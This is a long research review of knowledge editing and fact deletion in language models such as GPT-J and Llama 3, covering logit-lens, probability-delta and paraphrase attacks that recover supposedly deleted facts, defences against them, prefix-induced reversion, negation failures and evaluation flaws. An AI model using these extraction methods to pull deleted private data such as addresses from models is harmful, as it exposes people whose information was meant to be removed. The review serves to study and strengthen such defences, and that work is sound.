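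The delta test (the Probability Delta attack) looks at changes between neighbouring layers. For every token it computes

D(l+1) − D(l)

and it collects the tokens with the largest rises, the largest falls, or both. The reasoning is that a suppressed answer must first climb the rankings and later drop out of them. In GPT-J, though, the falls did not earn their place on the list. The best version took the two biggest risers at each of ten layers (8, 9 and 16 to 23).

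An attacker can run the rephrasing test just by sending prompts and receiving sampled replies. A paraphrasing model called DIPPER rewrites the prompt, and the attacker collects the edited model's replies to each rewritten version. Four rewordings with five samples each worked best.

This test is easier than a real attack would be because it uses the answer to select the prompts. Patil and colleagues gave DIPPER the full sentence, including the answer, kept the paraphrases that ended with the answer, and then cut the answer off. An attacker who doesn't know the answer can't select prompts this way, though a data owner checking on her own address could.

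### What came back

The 587 CounterFact and 454 zsRE facts already stored in GPT-J each had a one-token answer, and the model assigned that answer a probability of at least 0.02 before editing.

The first experiment used ROME with the empty-response objective on CounterFact. The deletion looked nearly perfect on the edited prompts, with a rewrite score of 99.6 out of 100. But with 20 guesses allowed (B = 20), the delta test recovered 37.7% of the original answers, the top-token test 36.8%, and rephrasing 29.0%. With a single guess, the delta test recovered 18%. Allowing more than 20 guesses added little.

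MEMIT did worse with the same objective on zsRE. Its rewrite score was 91.3, and the top-token test recovered 88.6% of the answers. Patil and colleagues suggest that spreading an edit over several layers may make it more vulnerable to attack, but they note that MEMIT did less damage to other facts, so its edits may have been weaker.

Of 24 combinations of method, dataset and objective tested on GPT-J, 19 had rewrite scores above 90. These scores did not reliably indicate whether the deleted answer could still be recovered. For ROME on CounterFact, the scores were all between 98.9 and 99.7, but recovery by the top-token test ranged from 1.7% to 99.2%.

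The main results include no figures for an unedited model, so it is hard to tell how much the edits achieved. However, two failed attempts at deletion by fine-tuning, reported in the appendix, can stand in for one. Their rewrite scores were 0.0 and 0.2, so they had hardly changed GPT-J. On these models, the top-token test recovered the answer for 99% of the facts, the delta test for 97% and rephrasing for 76%. ROME with the empty-response objective therefore cut recovery by more than half on every test. It fell far short of deleting the facts, but it did much more than change the last layer's output.

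Error injection (ordinary replacement with a false answer) looks like that kind of edit in the CounterFact results. After ROME replaced the original answers, the top-token test still found 99.2% of them, as many as in the nearly unchanged models. This would fit ROME's loss, which has no term for the original answer. But with the same loss, only 20.7% were recoverable on zsRE, and the paper's discussion does not explain the gap. The appendix gives 65% for Llama-2, but four of the six numbers in its GPT-J error-injection row match the Llama-2 row, which looks like a copying mistake. Somebody should rerun the error-injection experiments before anyone relies on the 99.2% figure.

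The gap between rephrasing and the other tests also varies by model. In Llama-2 (7 billion parameters), after ROME edits with the empty-response objective, rephrasing recovered 56% of the answers and the top-token test recovered 62%. ROME worked less well on this model, with a rewrite score of only 75. In GPT-2 XL, rephrasing recovered 6%, while the delta test recovered 34%.

### Defences that work against the lens

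If the original answer shows up in the middle layers, a developer can add removing it from those layers to the deletion objective. Patil and colleagues tried two such objectives. The edit still changes only the usual MLP matrices, but the search for the new value also accounts for what the logit lens would show in later layers.

The Head Projection defence penalises the edit whenever the original answer comes near the top k tokens in a chosen layer. With m as a safety margin, it minimises

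(1/|L|) Σ max(0, D(l)_answer − D(l)_k + m)

where the sum runs over the layers in the set L, D(l)_answer is the original answer's probability at layer l, and D(l)_k is the probability of the k-th most likely token there. Once the answer is safely below that token, the penalty is zero.

The maximum-entropy defence maximises the entropy of the token distribution read from each layer, −Σ D(l)_y log D(l)_y over all tokens y. This objective doesn't include the original answer. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, so if the defence succeeds, a layer's top four tokens are close to arbitrary.

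A third defence, aimed at the rephrasing test, applies the fact-erasure objective to the original prompt and five paraphrases at once. Each cell in the table gives two percentages of answers recovered from GPT-J at B = 20, first by the top-token test and then by rephrasing.

| Objective | ROME, CounterFact | MEMIT, CounterFact | ROME, zsRE | MEMIT, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty response | 36.8 / 29.0 | 67.1 / 49.3 | 36.8 / 13.0 | 88.6 / 29.3 |
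| Fact erasure | 22.2 / 22.8 | 39.2 / 34.1 | 41.4 / 15.6 | 42.5 / 22.2 |
| Error injection | 99.2 / 20.1 | 98.6 / 36.4 | 20.7 / 10.4 | 89.7 / 32.6 |
| Head Projection defence | 4.4 / 27.8 | 19.4 / 42.8 | 31.3 / 18.5 | 53.5 / 28.2 |
| Maximum entropy | 1.7 / 27.9 | 34.2 / 50.8 | 2.9 / 18.5 | 39.9 / 29.7 |
| Training on paraphrases | 56.4 / 29.3 | 56.0 / 41.9 | 84.8 / 29.1 | 46.0 / 27.8 |

With ROME, the maximum entropy defence cut recovery from the hidden layers to about 2% on CounterFact and 3% on zsRE. The delta test did about as poorly against it, recovering 2.4% on both datasets, but still recovered 20% on CounterFact and 57% on zsRE against the Head Projection defence. Patil and colleagues present the maximum entropy result as protection against an attack that the defence was not built for. The defence was not built for the delta test's scoring rule, but it covered layers 8, 9 and 16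 to 28, which include every layer the two attacks read. The protection also did not carry over to GPT-2 XL, where the delta test still recovered 41% after ROME edits and 61% after MEMIT edits.

Rephrasing still extracted the answer 28% of the time on CounterFact after ROME edits with maximum entropy, about as often as with the plain empty response. The defence flattened the hidden-state readings for the edited prompt, which is the prompt both hidden-state tests use. A reworded prompt produces different vectors, which the objective does not constrain. The 2% result therefore covers only the edited wording, read with one kind of lens. Patil and colleagues did not try a tuned lens or a trained probe, and they did not apply the lens to reworded prompts.

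### Why training on paraphrases failed, and what stronger edits cost

Training on paraphrases did worse than fact erasure on the original prompt alone in all four columns of the table, even though one would expect it to help against rephrasing. Patil and colleagues found that it works when the attacker uses the same paraphrases as the edit, but fails when the wording differs at all.

The defence also weakened the edits, with rewrite scores as low as 81 on zsRE, so part of the failure may come from requiring one edit to work for six prompts. Another possible reason is that, in ROME's algebra, the objective determines only the new value v\*, not what share of the edit reaches other keys. If paraphrases are added only to the objective, they can change what the edit writes but not which prompts it reaches.

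Ordinary fine-tuning has no such restriction, and its results are mixed. When Patil and colleagues fine-tuned the same matrix in GPT-J with a limit on how far each weight could move, training on paraphrases reduced how often rephrasing recovered the answer from 29% to 13%. In GPT-2 XL, training on paraphrases did not help (50% without it, 53% with it).

The GPT-J improvement came from a model that the fine-tuning had already damaged badly. Its accuracy on neighbouring facts had fallen by 27 percentage points with or without the paraphrases. Patil and colleagues report a similar tradeoff for more aggressive edits in general, which make rephrasing succeed less often but lower accuracy by 4.7 points on random facts and 27.8 on neighbouring ones. The standard ROME edits in their main experiment lowered accuracy by at most 1.0 and 9.6 points, respectively.

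They write the trade-off as a single quantity to minimise:

AttackSuccess@B + λ · Damage

A company deleting a home address might accept a large loss on neighbouring facts and so choose a small λ. A company that receives thousands of deletion requests could not accept that loss, because these figures measure the damage from deleting just one fact. Patil and colleagues do not fix a value for λ and report the two quantities separately.

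### How many answers would turn up by chance?

A prompt that ends in "is in" makes place names likely, and a list of twenty likely places will often contain the right one even if the model has no information about the subject. Random guessing is therefore too low a baseline, since twenty tokens drawn at random from GPT-J's vocabulary of about 50,400 would include the right one only 0.04% of the time.

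For example, a model never trained on text about the Autonomous University of Madrid could still produce "Spain" from the word "Madrid", so the test would count even a perfect deletion as a failure. The filter for known facts does not remove such guesses from the sample.

Patil and colleagues report no baseline for guessing, but it is easy to see how much one could matter. Let g be the share of facts whose answer would be on the list anyway, and r the share that the model really retains in readable form. If the two are independent, the observed success rate s is r + (1 − r)g, and so

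r = (s − g) / (1 − g)

With s = 38%, a guessing rate (g) of 10% would mean that 31% of the facts survived the edit (r). With g at 20%, r would be 23%, and with g at 30%, it would be 11%. Guessing makes much less difference to MEMIT's 89% on zsRE, where r would still be 84% with g at 30%.

Two results suggest that guessing does not explain all of the successes, though neither gives a value for g. The success rate was 18% with a single guess, which is hard to attribute to a long list of plausible places. Success also stopped growing at around twenty candidates, whereas a list that succeeded by covering more plausible answers should have kept gaining for longer, if more slowly.

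An easy, direct control would be to take lists from prompts about a different or invented subject, keeping the relation the same, and count how often they happen to contain the deleted answer. Comparing each list with the twenty most common answers for its relation would also work.

### Does a visible token amount to knowledge?

Even if guessing played no part, "Paris" could appear at layer 20 of a model that no longer places the Louvre in Paris for several reasons. The model may have computed the location in the usual way and then overridden it. It may also be activating concepts it associates with the Louvre, such as France, painting and Paris, without treating any of them as the answer to a question about location. The lens shows that a vector points towards the token "Paris", but not which relation between the Louvre and Paris caused this.

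*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a case in which a secret could be read from a model's internal vectors although the model could not use it. The experimenters suppressed the secret in a small controlled test model, but a probe, a simple classifier trained on those vectors, still detected it perfectly. They then fine-tuned the model for fifty steps on background text that never contained the secret. The secret's probability stayed below 0.003, compared with below 0.016 in a randomly initialised model. By that measure the edited model behaved like one that had never learned the secret, although the probe could read it throughout. Training on the secret itself brought it back within one to three steps, depending on which weights they had edited.

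In the privacy scenarios, it matters little whether the model uses the extracted answer, because a list containing the right address is a leak either way. But lens readings are only suggestive evidence that the model retains the fact. Stronger evidence would require an intervention, such as removing the "Paris" component from the middle layers and checking whether the model's other behaviour changes. The rephrasing results are better evidence than the lens readings, despite their favourable prompts, because the model itself gives the original answer when questioned, though here too it may be guessing.

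### Why do the two datasets differ so much?

The differences between CounterFact and zsRE have no consistent direction. ROME with the empty response gives 36.8% on the top-token test for both datasets, but from CounterFact to zsRE the delta test result rises from 38% to 59% and the rephrasing result falls from 29% to 13%. For MEMIT, the top-token result rises from 67% to 89%. With 587 facts, a rate near 38% is uncertain by about four points either way, so sampling error is too small to account for these changes.

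The form of the prompts is probably part of the explanation. CounterFact prompts are unfinished statements, so the next token is normally the answer. zsRE prompts are questions, and GPT-J, which was not trained for conversation, can continue a question in many ways. That might keep a one-word answer out of the sampled replies without removing it from the middle layers.

The edits also differed in strength. The Head Projection defence with ROME had a rewrite score of 99.7 on CounterFact and 90.5 on zsRE, and the top-token test recovered 4.4% and 31.3% of answers, respectively. Recovery was higher where editing was weaker, but error injection with ROME does not fit this pattern. Its rewrite scores on the two datasets were almost equal (99.3 and 99.4), while its recovery rates were 99.2% and 20.7%. The mix of relations is another likely cause, because a dataset with more questions about countries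 or languages has more guessable answers. Patil and colleagues do not separate these explanations, so the rates are best read as results for particular combinations of model, dataset and objective, not as general estimates of how much knowledge remains after editing.

### Later tests on other models

*REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) is the closest thing to an independent retest. It compares the Head Projection and maximum-entropy defences with its own deletion method on GPT-J and Llama 3. The tests used several hundred real email and web addresses that the models had memorised from their training text, as well as invented social security numbers that the models learned through fine-tuning on 200 sentences.

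Their logit-lens test takes the 100 most likely and the 100 least likely tokens from every layer. It includes the least likely tokens because an edit that pushes an answer to the bottom of the ranking makes it easy to spot there. They score resistance from 0, when some layer fully exposes the secret, to 100, when no layer exposes it.

| Secrets | Model | Head Projection defence | Maximum entropy |
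|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | Llama 3 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Email addresses | Llama 3 | 64.3 | 69.8 |
| Web addresses | Llama 3 | 26.3 | 32.9 |
| Social security numbers | GPT-J | 80.2 | 32.9 |
| Email addresses | GPT-J | 82.6 | 35.0 |

Maximum entropy came out slightly ahead on Llama 3 but far behind on GPT-J, where it had done so well with ROME. Both defences failed to hide the social security numbers they were meant to protect in Llama 3, and afterwards the model could reproduce only 4% (Head Projection) and 1% (maximum entropy) of the numbers it was supposed to keep. This test was harsher than the original because Ashuach and colleagues deleted 50 to 100 secrets at once instead of one. They were also promoting a competing method, though they tuned every method's settings.

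Their version of the delta test ranks tokens by changes in raw scores instead of probabilities. On Llama 3, it gave the *unedited* model a resistance score of 91 to 97, even though that model output the secrets when prompted. A high score on this test after an edit is therefore not evidence of deletion.

Patil, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, applied the approach to LLaVA-v1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. They edited an MLP layer with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that learns a low-rank change to a matrix (here of rank one, like ROME's), and tested 500 questions at B = 20. The top-token test recovered 30% of the answers after fact erasure and 78% after the empty response, and the delta test recovered 93% after the empty response. The Head Projection defence lowered the top-token figure to 3.6%, but fine-tuning the defended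 model on unrelated data raised it to 12%. LLaVA still receives the picture and may infer some answers from it, so the missing baseline for guessing matters even more here.

Two of the 2023 findings did not replicate in LLaVA. This time, the Head Projection defence also helped against reworded questions, reducing recovery from 39% to 10%. Training on paraphrases reduced recovery from 39% to 24%, even though the training questions had only an irrelevant opening added and the attack questions began with a jailbreak prompt, a text written to get round a model's restrictions. Another table in the same paper gives 46% and 26% for what appears to be the same comparison, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. After fact erasure, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA also resisted extraction better than the 7-billion-parameter version, which is encouraging but is based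 on only two sizes of one model.

Recent work also applies these tests to unlearning. *ST²U* (2026) samples 32 replies per prompt from unlearned models and finds that repeated sampling exposes more of the supposedly forgotten material. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) runs layer-by-layer logit-lens attacks on unlearned models. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) applies the logit lens to a newer model, Qwen2.5, after ROME edits, and reads the outputs of attention and MLP layers separately to see which still carry the original answer.

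## Why does an edited model return to the original answer in some contexts?

Rewording a prompt, or putting other text before an unchanged prompt, can bring back an answer that an edit replaced. Xie, Cao and colleagues studied the second effect in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (ACL 2025). In their opening example, an edited Llama 3 completes "The President of the United States is" with Donald Trump. When the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first, the model goes back to Joe Biden, its answer before the edit.

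They call such an edit superficial. If f′ is the edited model, o the original answer and o\* the new one, the definition has two conditions:

f′(x) = o\* and f′(a + x) = o

Here x is a prompt about the edited subject and relation, and a is the text placed before it. The edited model gives the new answer when prompted with x alone, but returns to the original answer when a comes before x.

### Three kinds of added text

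Xie and colleagues wrote three prefixes for each edit.

- **An encyclopedia summary** gives up to three sentences from Wikipedia about the original answer. For an edit that moves the headquarters of the CTV Television Network from Toronto to London, the prefix describes Toronto's population and region.
- **Repetition** gives the original answer several times in a row. In one case "Apple" appears ten times before "Tim Cook is employed by".
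- **A question** names the subject, the relation and the original answer together, as in "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Microsoft?"

They tested seven editing methods on three models tuned to follow instructions: Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion. The methods were ROME, r-ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PMET (another locate-and-edit method), ordinary fine-tuning, and MEND, which trains a separate network to compute the weight changes. The table gives the results for Llama 3 on CounterFact, in percent. A case counts as a reversion only if the model actually predicts the original answer. The efficacy column comes from the cases with an encyclopedia prefix.

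| Method | Efficacy | Reverts after encyclopedia summary | Reverts after repetition | Reverts after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100 | 55 | 62 | 38 |
| r-ROME | 97 | 55 | 64 | 40 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 53 | 40 | 37 |
| PMET | 95 | 70 | 67 | 39 |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 73 | 68 | 35 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 49 | 31 | 29 |
| MEND | 98 | 35 | 34 | 34 |

These percentages describe a test set that Xie and colleagues built from failed edits. They started with facts that the unedited model completed correctly, edited them with ROME, added the prefixes, and kept only the cases where the original answer came back. They repeated this with MEMIT and MEND and pooled the results, which gave them 1,011 cases from CounterFact and 469 from zsRE. Every case had therefore already reverted under at least one of the three methods. If the filtering was separate for each model, the three methods' rates must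 add up to at least 100%, and in the encyclopedia column they add up to 143%. ROME edits to ordinary facts should revert less often than in the table, but how much less is unknown because the paper does not give the number of facts before filtering.

In the table, facts that revert under one method often revert under another. AlphaEdit and PMET were not used in the selection, yet they have the highest reversion rates in the encyclopedia column. AlphaEdit's high rate is consistent with its design, which protects a layer's old outputs more strictly than ROME does. But AlphaEdit does not revert more often than the other methods on every model. On the smaller Qwen2.5, it reverted in 54% of the encyclopedia cases and ROME in 56%, and on the larger one, MEMIT (74%) was slightly worse than AlphaEdit (73%). The corrected r-ROME did no better than ROME on Llama 3.

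### Where the original answer comes back in

To trace the reversal, Xie and colleagues ran each edited model on the prompt with and without its prefix. They then repeated the run without the prefix, replacing one residual stream vector with the corresponding vector from the prefixed run. If this replacement alone moves the model away from the new answer, the inserted vector carries some of the prefix's effect.

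At the subject's last token, the swap had its main effect in early layers, where it lowered the probability of the new answer. At the prompt's last token, the effect was mainly in late layers, where the swap made the original answer more likely than the new one.

The logit lens showed a similar pattern at the subject's last token. In roughly layers 5 to 15 of Llama 3, the prefix made the new answer less probable, but the original answer still ranked below it in the early layers. Xie and colleagues conclude that the prefix weakens the build-up of the new answer at the subject without restoring much of the original answer there.

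ROME's algebra would predict the weakening, because words before the subject change the subject's key. The three sentences about Toronto are also much longer than the random prefixes that ROME averages over. If this explanation is right, a long passage on an unrelated topic should weaken the new answer too. The finding that little of the original answer accumulates at the subject is less certain, because it relies on the logit lens in early layers, where the lens may decode the vectors incorrectly.

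The late reversal seems to come from attention. At the prompt's last token, the logit lens showed a lower probability for the original answer in each MLP layer's output than in its input. For some late attention layers, including layer 27 of Llama 3 after ROME edits, the probability was higher in the output. When the experimenters zeroed the output of such layers, the swap at the last token no longer put the original answer ahead.

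They then looked for the individual attention heads responsible. They applied the logit lens to each head's output and switched off every head that gave the original answer a probability above 0.1. The table shows the average probability of each answer, in percent, before and after this step.

| Model and method | Original answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion), ROME | 57 → 36 | 16 → 21 |
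| Llama 3 (8 billion), MEMIT | 57 → 37 | 16 → 18 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion), ROME | 58 → 37 | 12 → 18 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion), MEMIT | 58 → 32 | 12 → 26 |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion), ROME | 56 → 40 | 14 → 21 |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion), MEMIT | 55 → 37 | 14 → 22 |

These heads help produce the original answer, but they are only part of the cause. In every row, the original answer is still more probable than the new one with these heads turned off. With ROME on Llama 3, the original answer lost 21.6 percentage points and the new answer gained only 4.2, so most of the lost probability went to other words. The experiment also doesn't test turning off an equal number of randomly chosen heads, which would show how much damage comes from removing any heads at all.

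### Are the heads copying or recalling?

All three prefixes contain the original answer, so a head might copy "Toronto" from the prefix to the end of the prompt instead of retrieving the location of CTV's headquarters. The logit lens would show "Toronto" in the output of either kind of head, and switching off either kind would make "Toronto" less likely. After ten repetitions of "Apple", a model might well answer that Tim Cook works for Apple even if its training data had never mentioned him.

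Xie and colleagues went a step further and split each head's output into parts. The output is

z = Σ σᵢ(vᵢ · x)uᵢ

where the uᵢ are fixed directions in the head's output matrix (its left singular vectors), and x is the information that the head has collected from earlier positions. Removing the 10% of directions that did most for the original answer lowered its probability from 61% to 49% with ROME on Llama 3. They take this as evidence that the directions encode the original knowledge. But x may already contain "Toronto" because the head has just read it in the prefix. The same directions could then serve to pass the word along.

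Every fact received all three prefixes, so a prefix that causes more reversions leaves more cases after the filter. On CounterFact, repetition left 484 cases, the encyclopedia summary 323 and the question 204, and the order is the same on zsRE. This looks more like copying than recall of a stored fact, because repetition supplies only the original answer, while the question is the only prefix that ties that answer to the subject and so should prompt recall best. However, the question might also cause fewer reversions because it casts doubt on the answer it names.

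The paper lacks three controls that could help separate copying from recall. The first would put a prefix about a different answer of the same kind, such as a summary of Montreal, before the CTV prompt. An edited model that outputs "Montreal" is copying, while one that outputs "Toronto", which is not in the prompt, is recalling. The second would measure how often a summary of London makes an unedited model output "London" for the CTV prompt. The third would switch off the suspect heads in an unedited model and give it the prompt without a prefix. If those heads store the fact, the model should no longer be able to recall it.

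Xie and colleagues' best evidence for recall comes from a small additional experiment on unlearning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to forget selected topics, then used an automatic search to find suffixes that made it answer again, which yielded 50 examples. Removing the top 10% of directions from the active heads lowered the original answer's probability from 54% to 29%. These suffixes need not contain the answer, so copying is a less obvious explanation. However, the search favors any suffix that produces the answer, including one that contains pieces of it, and the researchers don't mention checking for this.

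Patil and colleagues found that rephrased prompts that don't contain the original answer can also bring it back, so the model does recall it in some cases. It is still unclear how much of the reversion in these tests comes from recall.

### How unedited models react to the same pressure

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest to the missing control in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, where they gave passages to both edited and unedited versions of Llama 3. The model chose from a list of answers that included the original, the new one and sometimes "uncertain". The test used 1,000 zsRE questions on which the unedited model kept its answer when asked again.

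With no passage, the unedited model chose the new answer 33.7% of the time, and the model edited with AlphaEdit chose it 79.4% of the time. A passage supporting the original answer cut the edited model's rate to 5.9%, while a passage supporting the *new* answer raised the unedited model's rate from 33.7% to 88.5%. One passage was usually enough to change a model's answer, whether or not the model had been edited. A model can evidently follow a context that states an answer without having that answer stored in its weights, so the edited model's drop does not by itself show that the original answer remained there.

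Gu and colleagues conclude that editing disrupts the old knowledge without precisely overwriting it, because the passage supporting the original answer shifted the edited models' answers more than the unedited model's. For AlphaEdit, at least, the comparison is uneven, since the unedited model's rate could fall by only 33.7 points and the edited model's by 79.4. A fall in the rate also doesn't always mean a return to the original answer, because the models sometimes choose "uncertain".

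Their passages also push a model toward an answer more strongly than an encyclopedia summary would, because they state the answer outright, while a summary of Toronto may not mention CTV at all. The experiment is therefore a good test of how far models defer to a text, but only an indirect test of whether mentioning a city is enough.

Challenges that don't name the original answer seem to have less effect. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) edited models to correct their factual mistakes, then disputed the corrected answers for up to ten turns with remarks such as "Your answer to the original question is wrong." ROME and MEMIT edits held up almost unchanged on Llama 3 and Mistral (7 billion parameters), but every method's results fell sharply on the older Llama 2. The Llama 3 and Mistral results fit the idea that reversion depends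 partly on having the original answer in the prompt. They are far from proof, because the original answers were mistakes and may not have been strongly established in the models. The score is also the share of turns in which the model replies "Yes", so a model that tends to agree with everything would score well.

### When "is" and "is not" give the same answer

Text in front of a prompt can make an edit fail, but an edited model can also give the new answer when it shouldn't, such as when the prompt is negated. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, whose mother tongue the edit changes from French to English. The edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it also tends to say "English" when the prompt ends in "is not".

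They then reversed the edit, teaching the model that her mother tongue "is not English", and tested it on both prompts. They ran the resulting four combinations with nine locate-and-edit methods on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, making 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama 3, after MEMIT edits, gave the answer named in the edit (here "English"). The two middle columns should be low.

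| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" | Edit "is not", test "is not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 | 97.8 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 | 94.8 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 95.6 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 | 73.7 |

The third column shows that, on CounterFact, when a prompt states that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English, the model outputs that it is English four times out of five.

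Liu and colleagues suspect that an edit mainly ties the subject to the new answer, largely regardless of the words between them. One might expect this from ROME's algebra. Because "not" comes after the subject, it can't affect the key, so the edited matrix adds the same vector for "is" and "is not". The objective also has no term that makes "English" unlikely after the opposite wording.

Wiki-Counterfact, another set of false edits, is a clear exception. On Llama 3, after edits with "is", none of the nine methods produced the new answer in more than 9% of tests with "is not". This contradicts Liu and colleagues' statement that all methods collapse on all four datasets. The edits on Wiki-Counterfact were weaker, but MEMIT had 77.5% efficacy, so the later layers must have used the word "not". After an edit, the model's answer can still depend on the words that follow the subject.

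The larger problem is that the main results cover only edited models, and language models may handle negation badly without any editing. If an unedited model often completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", then the edited fact behaves much as the old one did, and the test reflects a trait of language models in general. Running the unedited model on the same prompts and counting how often it gives its own answer after "is not" would settle this. Repeating the test after a single edit would also help, since 2,000 edits may damage a model's handling of negation along with its other abilities.

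The negation test counts only the new answer, so it also doesn't measure whether the original answer survives. After an edit to "English", a model that said her mother tongue is not French would be right.

In a second test, which bears more directly on the original fact, Liu and colleagues asked the edited model to judge whether a statement such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5 gave the new answer to 93.4% of the plain CounterFact prompts but judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly. On zsRE the two figures were 96.5% and 48.8%. A model that answers "English" and then calls the same claim false may still be relying on the old fact, or it may just tend to answer "false". One result suggests that such tendencies affect the scores. On MQuAKE, editing with a method called EMMET had an efficacy of only 38.2%, yet 74.1% of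 the statements were judged correctly, which is hard to explain as knowledge of the edited facts. Figures for the unedited model would again help to separate these explanations.

### When the model has to write the whole answer

Many of the near-perfect scores in editing research also depend on help that no user would give, most importantly teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the tester appends the correct answer to the question and has the model predict all of the answer's tokens in a single pass. If the question is who Grete Stern married and the correct answer is Horacio Coppola, the model predicts "Coppola" after seeing "Horacio", even if it would have begun its own answer with another name. In free generation, the model continues from whatever it has written so far.

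*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares standard editing tests with a more realistic one, in which the model receives ordinary task instructions and writes freely until it stops, and another language model grades the reply. The standard tests cut the reply off at the length of the correct answer and give partial credit when only some tokens are correct. The comparison covered six editing methods, three models and three datasets: CounterFact, zsRE and QAEdit, a new set of 19,249 questions drawn from existing question-answering datasets.

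Their headline figure is an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier work. It applies to Llama 2 on QAEdit questions that the model had got wrong before editing, and two methods that don't rewrite the original weights, GRACE and WISE, pull it down a great deal. These two usually gave the right answer and then carried on into false statements. ROME (in its corrected version) reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. On Llama 3 the drop was smaller:

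| Llama 3, single edits | ROME: standard test | ROME: realistic test | MEMIT: standard test | MEMIT: realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 99.9 | 87.7 | 99.8 | 88.2 |
| zsRE | 99.6 | 82.0 | 98.2 | 80.3 |
| QAEdit | 98.7 | 69.1 | 96.7 | 64.9 |

This is good evidence that the usual scores are too high, but weaker evidence that edits attach to surface patterns. Yang and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time. When they added task instructions but kept teacher forcing and the other aids, ROME's score on Llama 3 fell only from 98.5% to 93.0%, and MEMIT's from 96.5% to 90.7%. They attribute most of the overestimate to teacher forcing and to cutting replies short. A model that gets "Horacio" wrong has failed to learn a two-word name, which is a different fault from producing the fact only in one setting. The researchers also did not count how often the wrong replies were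 the original answer.

Editing scores also count answers that the model guessed or already knew. Huang and colleagues found that an unedited Llama 2 already scored 37% on zsRE under a common evaluation method. When they used only questions they had confirmed each model answered wrongly before editing, MEMIT's success fell well below the 96% it had scored on zsRE. They also tested the same facts with reworded, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions. Every method that changed the model's weights raised average accuracy on these only slightly or lowered it.

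Multiple-choice questions give more direct evidence about surface patterns because they test whether a model that can write the new answer also prefers it to the original. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the result depended on the editing method. With RLEdit, which trains a separate network to compute the weight changes, Llama 3 wrote the new answer in free generation 72.5% of the time but chose it from the list only 41.9% of the time, not far above the unedited model's 33.7%. With AlphaEdit, the only locate-and-edit method they tested, the two figures were 78.0% and 79.4%.

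## Do related facts change with the edit, and can they give the deleted fact away?

Changing one fact usually changes others. When the footballer Lionel Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, he also began playing in a different league and living in a different country, while his date of birth stayed the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, define an edit's ripple effect as the set of other fact triples that a model has to add, modify or delete to match the world after the edit.

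Related facts that an edit leaves unchanged can reveal the original answer. An edit can also damage facts it wasn't meant to change.

### RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark, RippleEdits, from WikiData. The paper's abstract gives 5,000 edits, but the data table lists 4,000: 2,000 facts recently added to WikiData, 1,000 random ones, and 1,000 about subjects with frequently viewed Wikipedia pages. The recent edits are true, while the others are false, such as making London the capital of France. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions on average, about facts within two steps of the edited one.

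The questions cover six criteria. The table illustrates four of them with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The scores are the percentage of questions GPT-2 XL answered correctly, averaged over the three groups of facts.

| Criterion | What should hold after the edit | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings include Prince | 26.5 | 29.0 |
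| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The other two criteria are subject aliasing (the edit must also add the sibling for "Prince Roger Nelson") and preservation (Tyka Nelson must remain one of his siblings). Accuracy on aliasing was high, at least 86.8% in every setting, although Yan and colleagues found that renaming a subject moves its key far from k\*.

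Across GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, LLaMA (7 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), the methods that edit weights had average scores between 38% and 66%. Missing knowledge does not explain these low scores, because Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that worked on the prompt used to make them, and only test questions whose underlying facts the model could already produce before the edit.

They also tested in-context editing, which leaves the weights alone and puts a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before the question. On the random facts, LLaMA scored 82.5% this way and 48.7% after ROME edits. The model could therefore work out many consequences of a new fact when the prompt stated it. But in-context editing does not delete the original fact, because the model gives its original answer again when the prompt omits the sentence.

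A failed ripple test does not show that the old knowledge survived. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures for each of three models after ROME edits. GPT-2 XL kept its old answer in 27% of its failures, GPT-NeoX in 24% and LLaMA in 20.5%. In the rest, the models either avoided answering, for example by calling the matter a mystery, or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer.

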